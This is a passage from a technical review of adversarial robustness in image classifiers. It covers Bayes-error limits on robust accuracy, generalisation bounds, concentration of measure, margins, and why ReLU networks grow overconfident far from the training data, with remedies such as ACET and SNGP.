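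However, the deduction near boundaries looks too large. Suppose all of class A lies at the point 0 on a line, all of class B lies at 2.5, the two are equally common, and the radius is 1. A classifier that switches at 1.25 is correct everywhere within that radius of either point, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The formula gives an upper limit of 75% because it deducts blurred inputs that have moved towards the other class, even though no real inputs lie there.

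Attack tests also suggest a higher ceiling. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network that stays correct on 87.28% of test images under a strong set of attacks at an L2 radius of 0.5. The L2 ball of that radius contains the whole L∞ ball of radius 2/255, whose corners are 0.43 from its centre. The true figure may be lower, but the attacks would have to have missed adversarial examples on about a fifth of the test images for it to be as low as 67.49%.

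Researchers also disagree about how large the Bayes error of real images is. Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that image classes are well separated, and reply that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, over a third did not get a unanimous label. They put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and the clothing dataset FashionMNIST between 3.1% and 5.2%. That would cap plain accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 96.9% or lower, but the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. So the dataset's labels are evidently more predictable than the disagreement among people suggests. Whether the dataset's single label or the range of labels people give should count as correct depends on the application. For a medical scan on which specialists disagree, the best label may be a probability.

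The limit is much looser for probabilistic robustness. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, count an input as a success if its label is right and at most a share κ of its ball gets a different label. The best classifier under this rule gives each input the most common label in its ball. Moving the ball slightly changes little of what is in it, so the most common label can't flip straight away. Every input that meets the tolerance is therefore fully robust within some smaller ball, and for the L∞ norm in n dimensions the smaller radius is

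ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

For the earlier two-dimensional example, where 0.5% of a ball of radius 0.1 failed, this formula correctly gives 0.09 as the largest radius with no adversarial example. But the smaller ball shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 10%, the smaller ball's radius is about 1/1,900 of the original, so the requirement is hardly stricter than plain accuracy.

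Zhang and Sun therefore estimate a limit for CIFAR-10 more than 27 points above the limit for full robustness. A network trained for probabilistic robustness scored 90.63% at a radius of 2/255, within about 0.2 points of the limit. Taking a vote among 100 random neighbours of each input raised the scores of all three CIFAR-10 networks they tried by 0.1 to 5.3 points. The limit again depends on an estimate of how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions, so a score just below it doesn't rule out a better network.

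### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Bunzel traces the theory of why adversarial training reduces accuracy to two papers from 2019. In one, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that this loss is inherent. A small example shows how it can arise. Each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 100 weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.3 towards the label. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will use it. But an L∞ change of 0.6 can shift every weak feature away from the label, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that is as robust as possible at this radius must rely on that feature, and its accuracy falls to 95%.

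The other paper, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, divides a classifier's errors under attack into inputs it gets wrong even without perturbation and inputs it gets wrong only when someone perturbs them. Moving the decision boundary to reduce the second kind of error can increase the first.

In the example, the trade-off exists because the classes overlap within the perturbation radius. When the strong feature is wrong, a permitted change can erase all evidence of the correct label. Yang and colleagues reply that differently labelled images in the standard datasets are more than two radii apart, so those datasets don't force a trade-off. If so, any trade-off there comes from current training methods, and better ones could remove it.

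Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarially robust classifiers, with ordinary networks on the same datasets. The table shows the most robust network in each category. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these were still its best figures in July 2026.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
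|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Some entries are more accurate but less robust. The highest accuracy without attack among the L∞ entries is 81.5% on ImageNet and 95.2% on CIFAR-10, where the most accurate system combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

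Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs. The robust ImageNet entries are on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but only 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. The gap has also narrowed. Between 2019 and 2024, the average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks without attack rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%.

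On CIFAR-10, the most robust network gets 6.4% of test images wrong without any attack, and attacks at 8/255 succeed on another 18.3%, for a total of 24.7%. Uncertain labels can't explain much of this if an ordinary network matches 99.5% of the labels. Poor generalisation probably explains more, since Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was far more robust on its training images than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves a wider gap between training and test performance than methods aimed at random perturbations.

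Accuracy without attack is the relevant measure of reliability. Without attack, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has an error rate of 6.4%, about thirteen times the 0.5% of the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, the most robust network has an error rate of 21.2%, more than twice the 9.0% of the best ordinary one.

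## When does robustness imply accuracy on unseen inputs?

Robustness implies accuracy on unseen inputs if the classifier is correct where it is robust and the inputs used to check this are typical of future ones. Two theorems quantify this. One divides the input space into cells and bounds how badly the training data can misrepresent them. The other uses the distance between inputs and errors to bound the error rate. Both theorems are sound, but on image data neither improves much on estimating the error rate by counting mistakes.

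### Robustness over cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide all possible examples into K cells before anyone sees the training data. An example here is an input together with its correct label. A training procedure is robust in their sense if, whenever a training example s shares a cell with any other possible example z,

|loss at s − loss at z| ≤ ε(S),

where S is the training set. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, ε(S) is 0 if the classifier is either right throughout or wrong throughout every cell that contains a training example. Otherwise it is 1.

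A classifier that gives a single answer throughout the norm ball of radius γ around each training input meets this definition with ε(S) = 0. To show this, we can divide the input space into regions less than γ across and split each region into one cell per label. Any example that shares a cell with a training example then has the same correct label and lies within γ of it, so the classifier gives both the same answer.

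The theorem assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from the distribution that future examples will come from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the average loss on the training set and the expected loss on a new example is then at most

ε(S) + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative training set. The term ε(S) allows for a new example having a different loss from the training examples in its cell. The square root allows for the training set having too many examples from some cells and too few from others. The square root grows with K because the proof has to account for a training set that over-represents any of the 2^K possible collections of cells.

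The always-dog classifier is robust in this sense too. Two cells are enough, "dog" and "not a dog", because the classifier is right throughout one and wrong throughout the other. With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem puts its error rate on new pictures within 0.3 percentage points of its error rate on the training pictures, which is about 90%. Robustness over cells therefore implies generalisation, but accuracy also requires a low training error.

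### How large the bound is in practice

On the unit square, a 250 × 250 grid makes 62,500 small squares. Suppose that ε(S) is 0 and that each small square only ever contains points of one colour, so that K is 62,500. With a million training points, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the remaining term is

√((2 × 62,500 × 0.693 + 2 × 3.00)/1,000,000) ≈ 0.29.

The theorem therefore does not rule out that a classifier with no training errors mislabels 29% of new points. Zhao and colleagues estimated a pmi of 0.49% on such a grid. If both colours can occur in every small square, K doubles and the term rises to 0.42. Even with one colour per square, reducing the term to 0.005 would take about 3.5 billion training points.

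The bound is much weaker for images. It is uninformative once it reaches 1, which happens when K exceeds about 0.72n. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the partition can therefore have at most about 43,000 cells. Splitting just twelve pixels into "dark" and "light", combined with the ten labels, makes 40,960 cells, and a thirteenth pixel would double that. The partition would have to ignore the other 772 pixels, so each cell would contain such varied images that the classifier would almost certainly be right on some and wrong on others, which makes ε(S) equal to 1. Smaller cells would lower ε(S) but raise K.

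Most of those cells will never contain an image. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, used this to reduce the cost of a large K. For a loss between 0 and 1, they replaced the square root with

(√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n,

where T is the number of cells that contain at least one training example. K now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof works because the empty cells can only have whatever probability the occupied cells leave over. If the occupied cells have nearly all of it, the empty ones can't matter much, however many there are.

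On the square, the new term is about 0.10 if the million points fall in only 100 of the 62,500 cells. It is smaller than the original 0.29 when the points occupy fewer than about 845 cells. If they occupy every cell, the term is 4.2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted cells for seven image datasets and found that T was far smaller than K in all of them. But a useful bound also needs T to be far smaller than n. Their cells were 0.1 wide, so CIFAR-10 has about 10^3072 of them. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured imply that nearly every CIFAR-10 training image has a cell to itself, so T is close to n. The original term is then a number with more than 1,500 digits, while the new term is roughly equal to 14,000. The new term is far smaller but still too large to be useful, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

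Another experiment used much coarser cells, made by reducing each image to three random combinations of its pixels. About 60,000 images occupied fewer than 30 of the 100 cells. With 30 occupied cells and δ = 0.05, the new term is 0.16 and the original is 0.05. So the new bound improves on the original when K is huge, but can be worse otherwise. The experiments compared only K and T because ε(S) is the same in both bounds. Cells this coarse would probably make ε(S) equal to 1.

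### When one mistake makes the bound empty

With the right-or-wrong loss, ε(S) equals 1 if any cell contains both a correctly classified training example and a possible mistake. In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) proved that if the classes overlap, this happens even to the best possible classifier, for any finite partition of the overlapping region. They therefore used averages over cells instead of the worst cell, and tested the resulting bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 cells.

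| Quantity that limits the error rate | Range over the 20 networks |
|---|---|
| Worst change in loss within any cell (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 1.34–1.53 |
| Worst change within each cell, averaged over cells | 1.33–1.53 |
| Average change within each cell, averaged over cells | 0.55–0.92 |
| Average loss within each cell, averaged over cells | 0.44–0.63 |
| *Measured error rate, for comparison* | 0.16–0.30 |

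The two bounds below 1 are informative, but they depend on averages within cells, which Than and colleagues estimated from 50,000 labelled validation images. With the same images, one can count the mistakes and conclude, at the same 99% confidence, that the true error rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points above the measured one. The bounds are better understood as theory about why networks generalise than as a way to measure reliability.

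Other methods of deriving a bound have had a similar problem. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), most earlier non-vacuous bounds applied to small networks, or to networks that had first been compressed or randomised. When a network has been changed in this way, it isn't clear whether the guarantee applies to the original.

### From distance to error rate

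The other theorem has no cells. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and call the set of misclassified inputs the error set. If the error set has probability μ, then at least half of all inputs lie within L2 distance

σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. Among all sets with probability μ, the one with the fewest inputs near it is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. A half-space with probability μ begins σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the centre of the distribution, so half of all inputs are within that distance of it. An error set of any other shape is at least as close to at least as many inputs.

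Read backwards, the theorem turns robustness into reliability. If more than half of fresh inputs have no error within 3σ, then μ is below 1 − Φ(3), or about 0.14%. Without the geometry, the same finding would show only that more than half of inputs are classified correctly. More generally, if a share a of inputs have an error within distance r, then

μ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ).

With r = 0, this is μ ≤ a. With a = 10%, increasing r from 0 to σ lowers the limit on the error rate from 10% to 1.1%.

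These formulas don't include the number of dimensions, but it changes what counts as near. In 3,072 dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 78σ apart, but an error set with a probability of 0.1% is within 3.1σ of half of all inputs. So even very rare errors are close to most inputs, compared with the typical distance between inputs.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested a version of this theorem on data they could describe exactly. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. A search restricted to the inner sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the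 closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Points on this sphere behave much like Gaussian inputs with σ = 1/√500, so a distance of 0.18 is about 4σ. That would put the error rate at no more than about 3 in 100,000. The search started at only 100 points, and 100 correct answers alone would rule out only error rates above 3%, so using distances can give a much tighter limit. However, the search may have missed closer errors, and a strict limit on μ requires a proof that there are none.

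Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network made enough mistakes to measure its error rate, its errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. On this dataset, a network's errors could be much further away only if they were rarer.

### What the distance argument assumes

The argument requires an error to mean a wrong answer. If we instead measured the distance to the nearest *change of answer*, the always-dog classifier would seem to have a μ of zero, because its answer never changes. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by counting a perturbed input as an error only if the classifier's answer differs from the perturbed input's own correct label, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

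Some theorems define adversarial examples differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a theorem that even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples if inputs are spread through a high-dimensional cube without being too concentrated. This can be true only if a changed answer counts as an error even where the correct label has also changed. Such a theorem limits how robust a classifier can be, but it can't be used to infer an error rate.

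The inputs must also be concentrated, which means that any set with a noticeable probability is close to nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs are concentrated. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but copies of a single photograph with Gaussian noise added are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the theorem to this case in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to copies of a CIFAR-10 image, and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. Then half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, although a typical copy is 5.5 from the original.

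For the five networks tested, the measured distances were close to the theoretical limit. This helps explain adversarial examples, since a network that makes occasional mistakes in noise must have errors close to most noisy images. But μ here is the error rate on noisy copies of one photograph, which would be close to the pmi only in an unusual application, such as a fixed scene viewed through a noisy sensor.

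### How concentrated real images are

Whether the argument works for photographs depends on how much an error set must grow when every input within distance ε of it is added. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for the region that grows least among those with at least a given probability. They covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used half-spaces instead and found regions that grow much less. The table gives the share of test inputs in each region before and after adding every input within distance ε.

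| Data | L∞ radius | Method of Mahloujifar and colleagues | Method of Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions | 1 standard deviation | 6.21% → 89.75% | 5.20% → 26.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

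The Gaussian row is a check on the methods because its exact answer is known. For a region with a probability of 5%, that answer is 25.95%. Half-spaces come very close to it, and boxes are far off.

Both teams asked whether concentration makes robust image classifiers impossible, and it clearly does not. But their result also limits how much robustness can guarantee about reliability. Suppose a tester finds that 6.28% of fresh CIFAR-10 images have an error within 8/255. The error rate is then at most 6.28%, because a misclassified image is at distance zero from an error. No argument from the distribution alone can lower that limit below about 5.2%, because Prescott and colleagues found a region of that size with 6.28% of images within 8/255 of it. Using distance therefore lowers the limit by at most about one percentage point. In the Gaussian data, a similar finding would lower it from 26%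 to about 5%.

A trained network's errors may look nothing like a half-space. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues cite an error rate of 12.70%, rising to 52.96% under attack at 8/255. Even with their looser method, they found a region with a probability of 14.22% that grew only to 29.21%. The network's errors are evidently scattered much more widely than they need to be. If somebody could prove that all trained networks have errors scattered like this, we could infer more about error rates from distance. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) takes a step in this direction by considering only error regions where the labels are uncertain. Restricting the regions can only increase the smallest possible growth.

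A classifier whose errors lie farther from the images can even be less accurate than one whose errors lie closer. Gilmer and colleagues constructed two half-spaces for MNIST. The first contained about 1% of the images and was on average 6.5 away from an image. The second contained only 0.01% but was on average 0.084 away, because it lay in a direction in which digits hardly vary. A classifier whose errors filled the second half-space would be far less robust than one whose errors filled the first, but its error rate would be a hundred times lower.

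Errors like those in the nearer half-space seem to be common in trained networks. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial image task with a known true boundary and practically unlimited training data. The networks' ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people would also find hard. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search could use only images that the task might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest tended to be near the true boundary. If real tasks are similar, most of the errors that attacks find are on inputs with almost no probability under the operational profile, so we can infer little about the pmi from the distance to them.

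### Robustness must generalise too

Measuring distances to the decision boundary at the training inputs overestimates the distances at unseen inputs, because training moves the boundary away from the training inputs. For example, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks about twice as often on its training images as on test images. Collecting fresh inputs takes more work but avoids this bias.

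Random noise produces the same pattern. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15. It was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on test images with the same noise. A network with ordinary training was 95% accurate on clean test images.

One reason is that robustness takes more data than accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues cite a 2018 proof of this by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, and their own spheres experiments illustrate it. They trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers. The network is right everywhere only if each number falls within a known range. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet most of the 500 numbers were out of range. The deviations cancelled out at a typical point, but an attacker could still find points where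 they added up. When the network was trained on fresh points throughout, all 500 numbers ended up in range and there were no adversarial examples.

For images, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently. They also prove that this training produces a robust classifier if the samples cover the realistic inputs densely enough, but the distances between CIFAR-10 images suggest that the training set is far too sparse.

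More training on the same data doesn't help and may make things worse. In robust overfitting, a network keeps becoming more robust on its training images while its robustness on new images stalls or falls. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Leslie Rice and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training suffers from this significantly. Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical upper limit on the gap between training and test loss in adversarial training. Part of that limit doesn't shrink as the training set grows, and it increases with the perturbation radius and the number of training steps. The limit is consistent with robust overfitting and suggests stopping early, although an upper limit can't prove that the gap will be large.

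Test robustness has improved a lot since 2018. The 2018 network that Mahloujifar and colleagues cite correctly classified about 47% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack at 8/255, while the best network in Bunzel's comparison correctly classified 75%. The newer figure also comes from strong attacks, so the real improvement may be larger. But a robustness figure is evidence about future inputs only if it comes from inputs that were not used in training.

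### Do larger margins mean better generalisation?

The margin at an input is its distance from the decision boundary. Xu and Mannor's theorem gives a reason to expect networks with large margins to generalise well, because larger margins allow larger cells. In d dimensions, doubling the margin divides the number of cells by about 2^d. But for images the bound is too loose to guarantee anything even then, so whether these networks generalise well has to be tested by experiment.

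Within a single network, the margin at an input gives some information about whether the network classifies that input correctly. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) reports that networks trained on MNIST had larger margins at the pictures they classified correctly than at those they got wrong.

The same paper shows that a network can have a margin without any training. Its main theorem is about networks with random weights whose inputs are strings of n bits. On average, the nearest string that gets a different answer differs in at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits, which is about 4 for n = 784. For a classifier picked at random from all possible ones, changing a single bit is enough. If the bits are flipped in random order, it takes about n/3 flips, or roughly 260, to change the network's answer. Since these networks are untrained,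 this much robustness comes from the way they are built.

Comparisons between networks give mixed results. On the spheres, larger distances came with lower error rates across all three designs. But on photographs, adversarial training increases margins while lowering accuracy and widening the generalisation gap.

The 20 ImageNet networks of Than and colleagues provide little evidence that robustness predicts test accuracy. The sum of training error and ε(S) had a correlation of −0.956 with test accuracy, so networks with a lower sum were nearly always more accurate. But ε(S) was at or very near its maximum of 1 for every network, so training error accounted for almost all of the correlation.

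## Why is far from the training data not the same as far from the decision boundary?

An input's distance from the training data depends on which examples the engineer collected, while its distance from the decision boundary depends on where the trained classifier switches labels. An unfamiliar input can be far from both, and the classifier may then give a confident and very robust answer that no training example supports.

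### Two distances, four combinations

The distance from the data is the distance to the nearest training input, as in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025). The distance from the boundary, or margin, is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier's top two labels tie. A typical CIFAR-10 test image is about fifteen perturbation radii from its nearest training image, so "near the data" is used loosely here to mean about as near as ordinary new inputs are.

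| | Near the boundary | Far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the data** | An ordinary photograph of a ship that a tiny change turns into a "plane" | A typical ship, much like many training examples, that stays a "ship" under large changes |
| **Far from the data** | A submarine, when training included none, with almost equal scores for "ship" and "plane" | Coloured static that the classifier labels "ship" with near certainty |

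Both cases in the top row occur in practice. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) studies a network trained to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. One picture was 0.178 from the boundary in L2 distance, while another was 2.14 away.

In the bottom row, the hesitant answer is easier to deal with. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar inputs usually get a lower top score than familiar ones, and higher scores for the remaining classes. But *CORE* (2026) points out that methods that look only at the scores can't detect an unfamiliar input whose scores are confident.

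Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) treat the two distances separately in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. Their program looks up the training examples within a fixed distance of a new input, in the input space and in the network's hidden layers. It marks the prediction "I know" if all of these examples have the predicted label, "I may know" if their labels conflict, and "I don't know" if there are no examples within that distance. Conflicting labels tend to occur near the decision boundary, but inputs marked "I don't know" can lie at any distance from it.

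### A linear example

Suppose each input is a single number. The red training examples cluster at −2 and the green ones at +2, and a logistic classifier gives

probability of green = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The classifier's boundary is at 0, and its probability of green at the green cluster is 88%. An input at 50 is 48 from the nearest training example and 50 from the boundary, and the classifier's probability of green there is only about 2 × 10^-22 below 1. A verifier would also certify the answer at a radius of 49.

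None of this is evidence that green is correct. If the correct label switched back to red at 10, the classifier would fit every training example just as well, but it would be wrong at every point within 40 of the input. The margin is large because the classifier extends a straight-line trend far beyond the training data.

A margin as large as 50 should make us suspicious. An input's margin can exceed that of its nearest training input by at most the distance between the two. Here the nearest training input has a margin of 2 and is 48 away, so 50 is the largest margin possible. If an input's margin is much larger than that of any training input, the input must be far from the data.

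A different classifier can have the same boundary without the false confidence. If the green score is 5e^−(x−2)² and the red score is 5e^−(x+2)², each cluster's influence fades with distance, but the boundary is still at 0 and every input has the same margin as before. The probability of green is 99.3% at the green cluster, 50.02% at 5, and practically 50% at 50. A robustness check would give identical results for both classifiers because it uses only the labels they assign.

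### Why ReLU networks become more confident further out

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that almost all such networks behave like the logistic classifier at large distances.

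At any input, each hidden unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every class score is a linear function of the input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is convex and has flat sides. There are finitely many patterns, and so finitely many regions.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. The line can't return to a convex region it has left, so after passing through finitely many regions it must stay in one forever. In that last region, the score for class k is

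f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest v_k · x therefore has a lead over each other class that eventually grows in proportion to α. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives this class a probability of

1/(1 + the sum of e^−lead over the other classes),

which approaches 1 as the leads grow. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the probability is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10.

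The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. It then holds for every input except a negligible set where classes tie for the largest v_k · x. A network with constant output, like the always-dog classifier, can violate the condition, but Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network doing so.

The margin also grows as an input is scaled up. Far from the origin, the constant terms hardly matter, so the label depends almost entirely on the input's direction, and each class occupies one or more cones. Moving outward inside a cone takes the input further from the cone's sides, which are the decision boundary. Scaling up an input therefore makes the network's answer more confident and more robust, without adding any evidence that the answer is right.

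Hein and colleagues point out that two common remedies fail. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, so a larger α still reaches the same confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high. But they also proved that classifiers whose scores fade with distance, like the second one in the linear example, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. In that example, the probabilities stay between 49% and 51% at any point at least 2.5 from both clusters.

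The theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and so can't be scaled up without limit. An experiment tested whether the problem affects images anyway by scaling up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After the pixel values were moved back into the valid range, the network was still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four datasets.

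The proposed remedy is a training method called ACET. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. For each one, a search finds the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and the network is trained to make its class probabilities on that image more equal. The table shows the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks, for which the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Images | Standard training | ACET |
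|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

ACET didn't reduce accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for standard training. Confidence also fell sharply on house numbers but barely changed on CIFAR-100 and the classrooms. A camera is far more likely to produce photographs like those than noise. The theorem still applies to a network trained this way, and scaled-up noise still reached 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem.

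### Distance awareness

One such architecture is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). They call a classifier distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty always rises with distance from the training data. They want this because the correct labels far from the data could be anything, and the safest prediction in that worst case, under the usual scoring rules, gives every label the same probability.

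Their formal definition uses the average squared distance to the training inputs, which can give odd results when the data form clusters. In the linear example, with half the data in each cluster, that average is x² + 4, so it is lower at 0, where there are no data, than at either cluster. The nearest-input definition doesn't have this problem.

The last layer of an ordinary network keeps it from being distance aware. The hidden layers turn the input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer computes a score h(x) · β_k for each class, where β_k is a list of weights. Two classes tie along a flat boundary in feature space, and the difference between their scores is proportional to the distance from that boundary. Softmax confidence depends only on these differences. The training inputs determined the weights but don't appear in the formula.

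SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each score a variance as well as a best estimate. The model compares the new input with each training input xᵢ through

kᵢ = exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²/2),

which is 1 when the features are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The variance is 1 − kᵀVk, where k is the list of all the kᵢ and V is a matrix computed from the training data. Far from all the training features, k is close to zero and the variance approaches its maximum of 1. The classifier averages its softmax probabilities over the range of scores that the variance allows, which moves them towards equality. To keep the cost down, Liu and colleagues approximate this calculation with 1,024 random features.

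This is not enough on its own, because the Gaussian process measures distance between features, not inputs. Hidden layers can discard any difference that doesn't help separate the training classes, so a very unfamiliar input may have the same features as a training image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a similar objection to detectors based on feature distance, because they test whether an input's features are unusual instead of whether the input comes from a different distribution.

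Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent this by limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a distance. In the networks Liu and colleagues use, each block of layers adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most a fraction a of any change in x, the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − a and at most 1 + a. Over 11 blocks with a = 0.1, the distance between two inputs' features is between 31% and 285% of the distance between the inputs. With a = 0.9, the lower limit is one part in 100 billion, which is almost no guarantee, so researchers have to measure whether a real network preserves distances.

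In two-dimensional tests, ensembles of ordinary networks were confident about a cluster of unfamiliar points far from the data. With only the Gaussian process layer, uncertainty still largely followed the decision boundary. With both changes, it looked much like that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues scored how well uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. A standard network scored 0.781, networks with either change alone scored about 0.975, and a network with both scored 0.990. Accuracy was 95.9% with both changes, compared with 96.0% for the standard network.

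Later tests mostly support SNGP but leave some doubt about why it works. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compared it with similar single-network methods on street scenes with image corruption or changed driving conditions. Of these, only SNGP consistently did better than ordinary softmax uncertainty, and ensembles were better calibrated than most of the single-network methods. In a separate test on rotated digits, stronger regularisation didn't clearly improve SNGP's calibration, although one would expect it to if preserving distances were the cause.

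*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares a variant of SNGP with deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features. The variant's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with a reference measure of the uncertainty due to limited data, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning. Spectral normalisation could explain the difference by restraining the weights rather than by preserving distances. The paper therefore includes a comparison with networks that use strong weight decay, which restrains the weights but is not designed to preserve distances.

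SNGP has also been useful outside the standard benchmarks. On unfamiliar medical images, it spread its probabilities more evenly than a standard network did (*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, 2026). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes it as one of the strongest single-network methods, with results close to an ensemble's for much less computation. Unlike an ensemble, however, it can't represent the disagreement between different networks that fit the training data equally well.

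### How far real images are from the boundary

Computing the exact margin of an image is impractical for a deep network, so researchers search for the closest boundary point they can find, whose distance from the image is only an upper limit on the margin. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used several optimisation programs, which nearly always found the same point. They also tested a common shortcut that estimates the margin from the slope of the scores at the image. Except very close to the boundary, its estimates were far too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

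In one experiment, 89% of the straight lines between pairs of correctly labelled ship images stayed entirely within the region the network labels "ship". The midpoint of such a line is an average of the two images and may look like neither. The network's regions evidently extend well beyond its training images.

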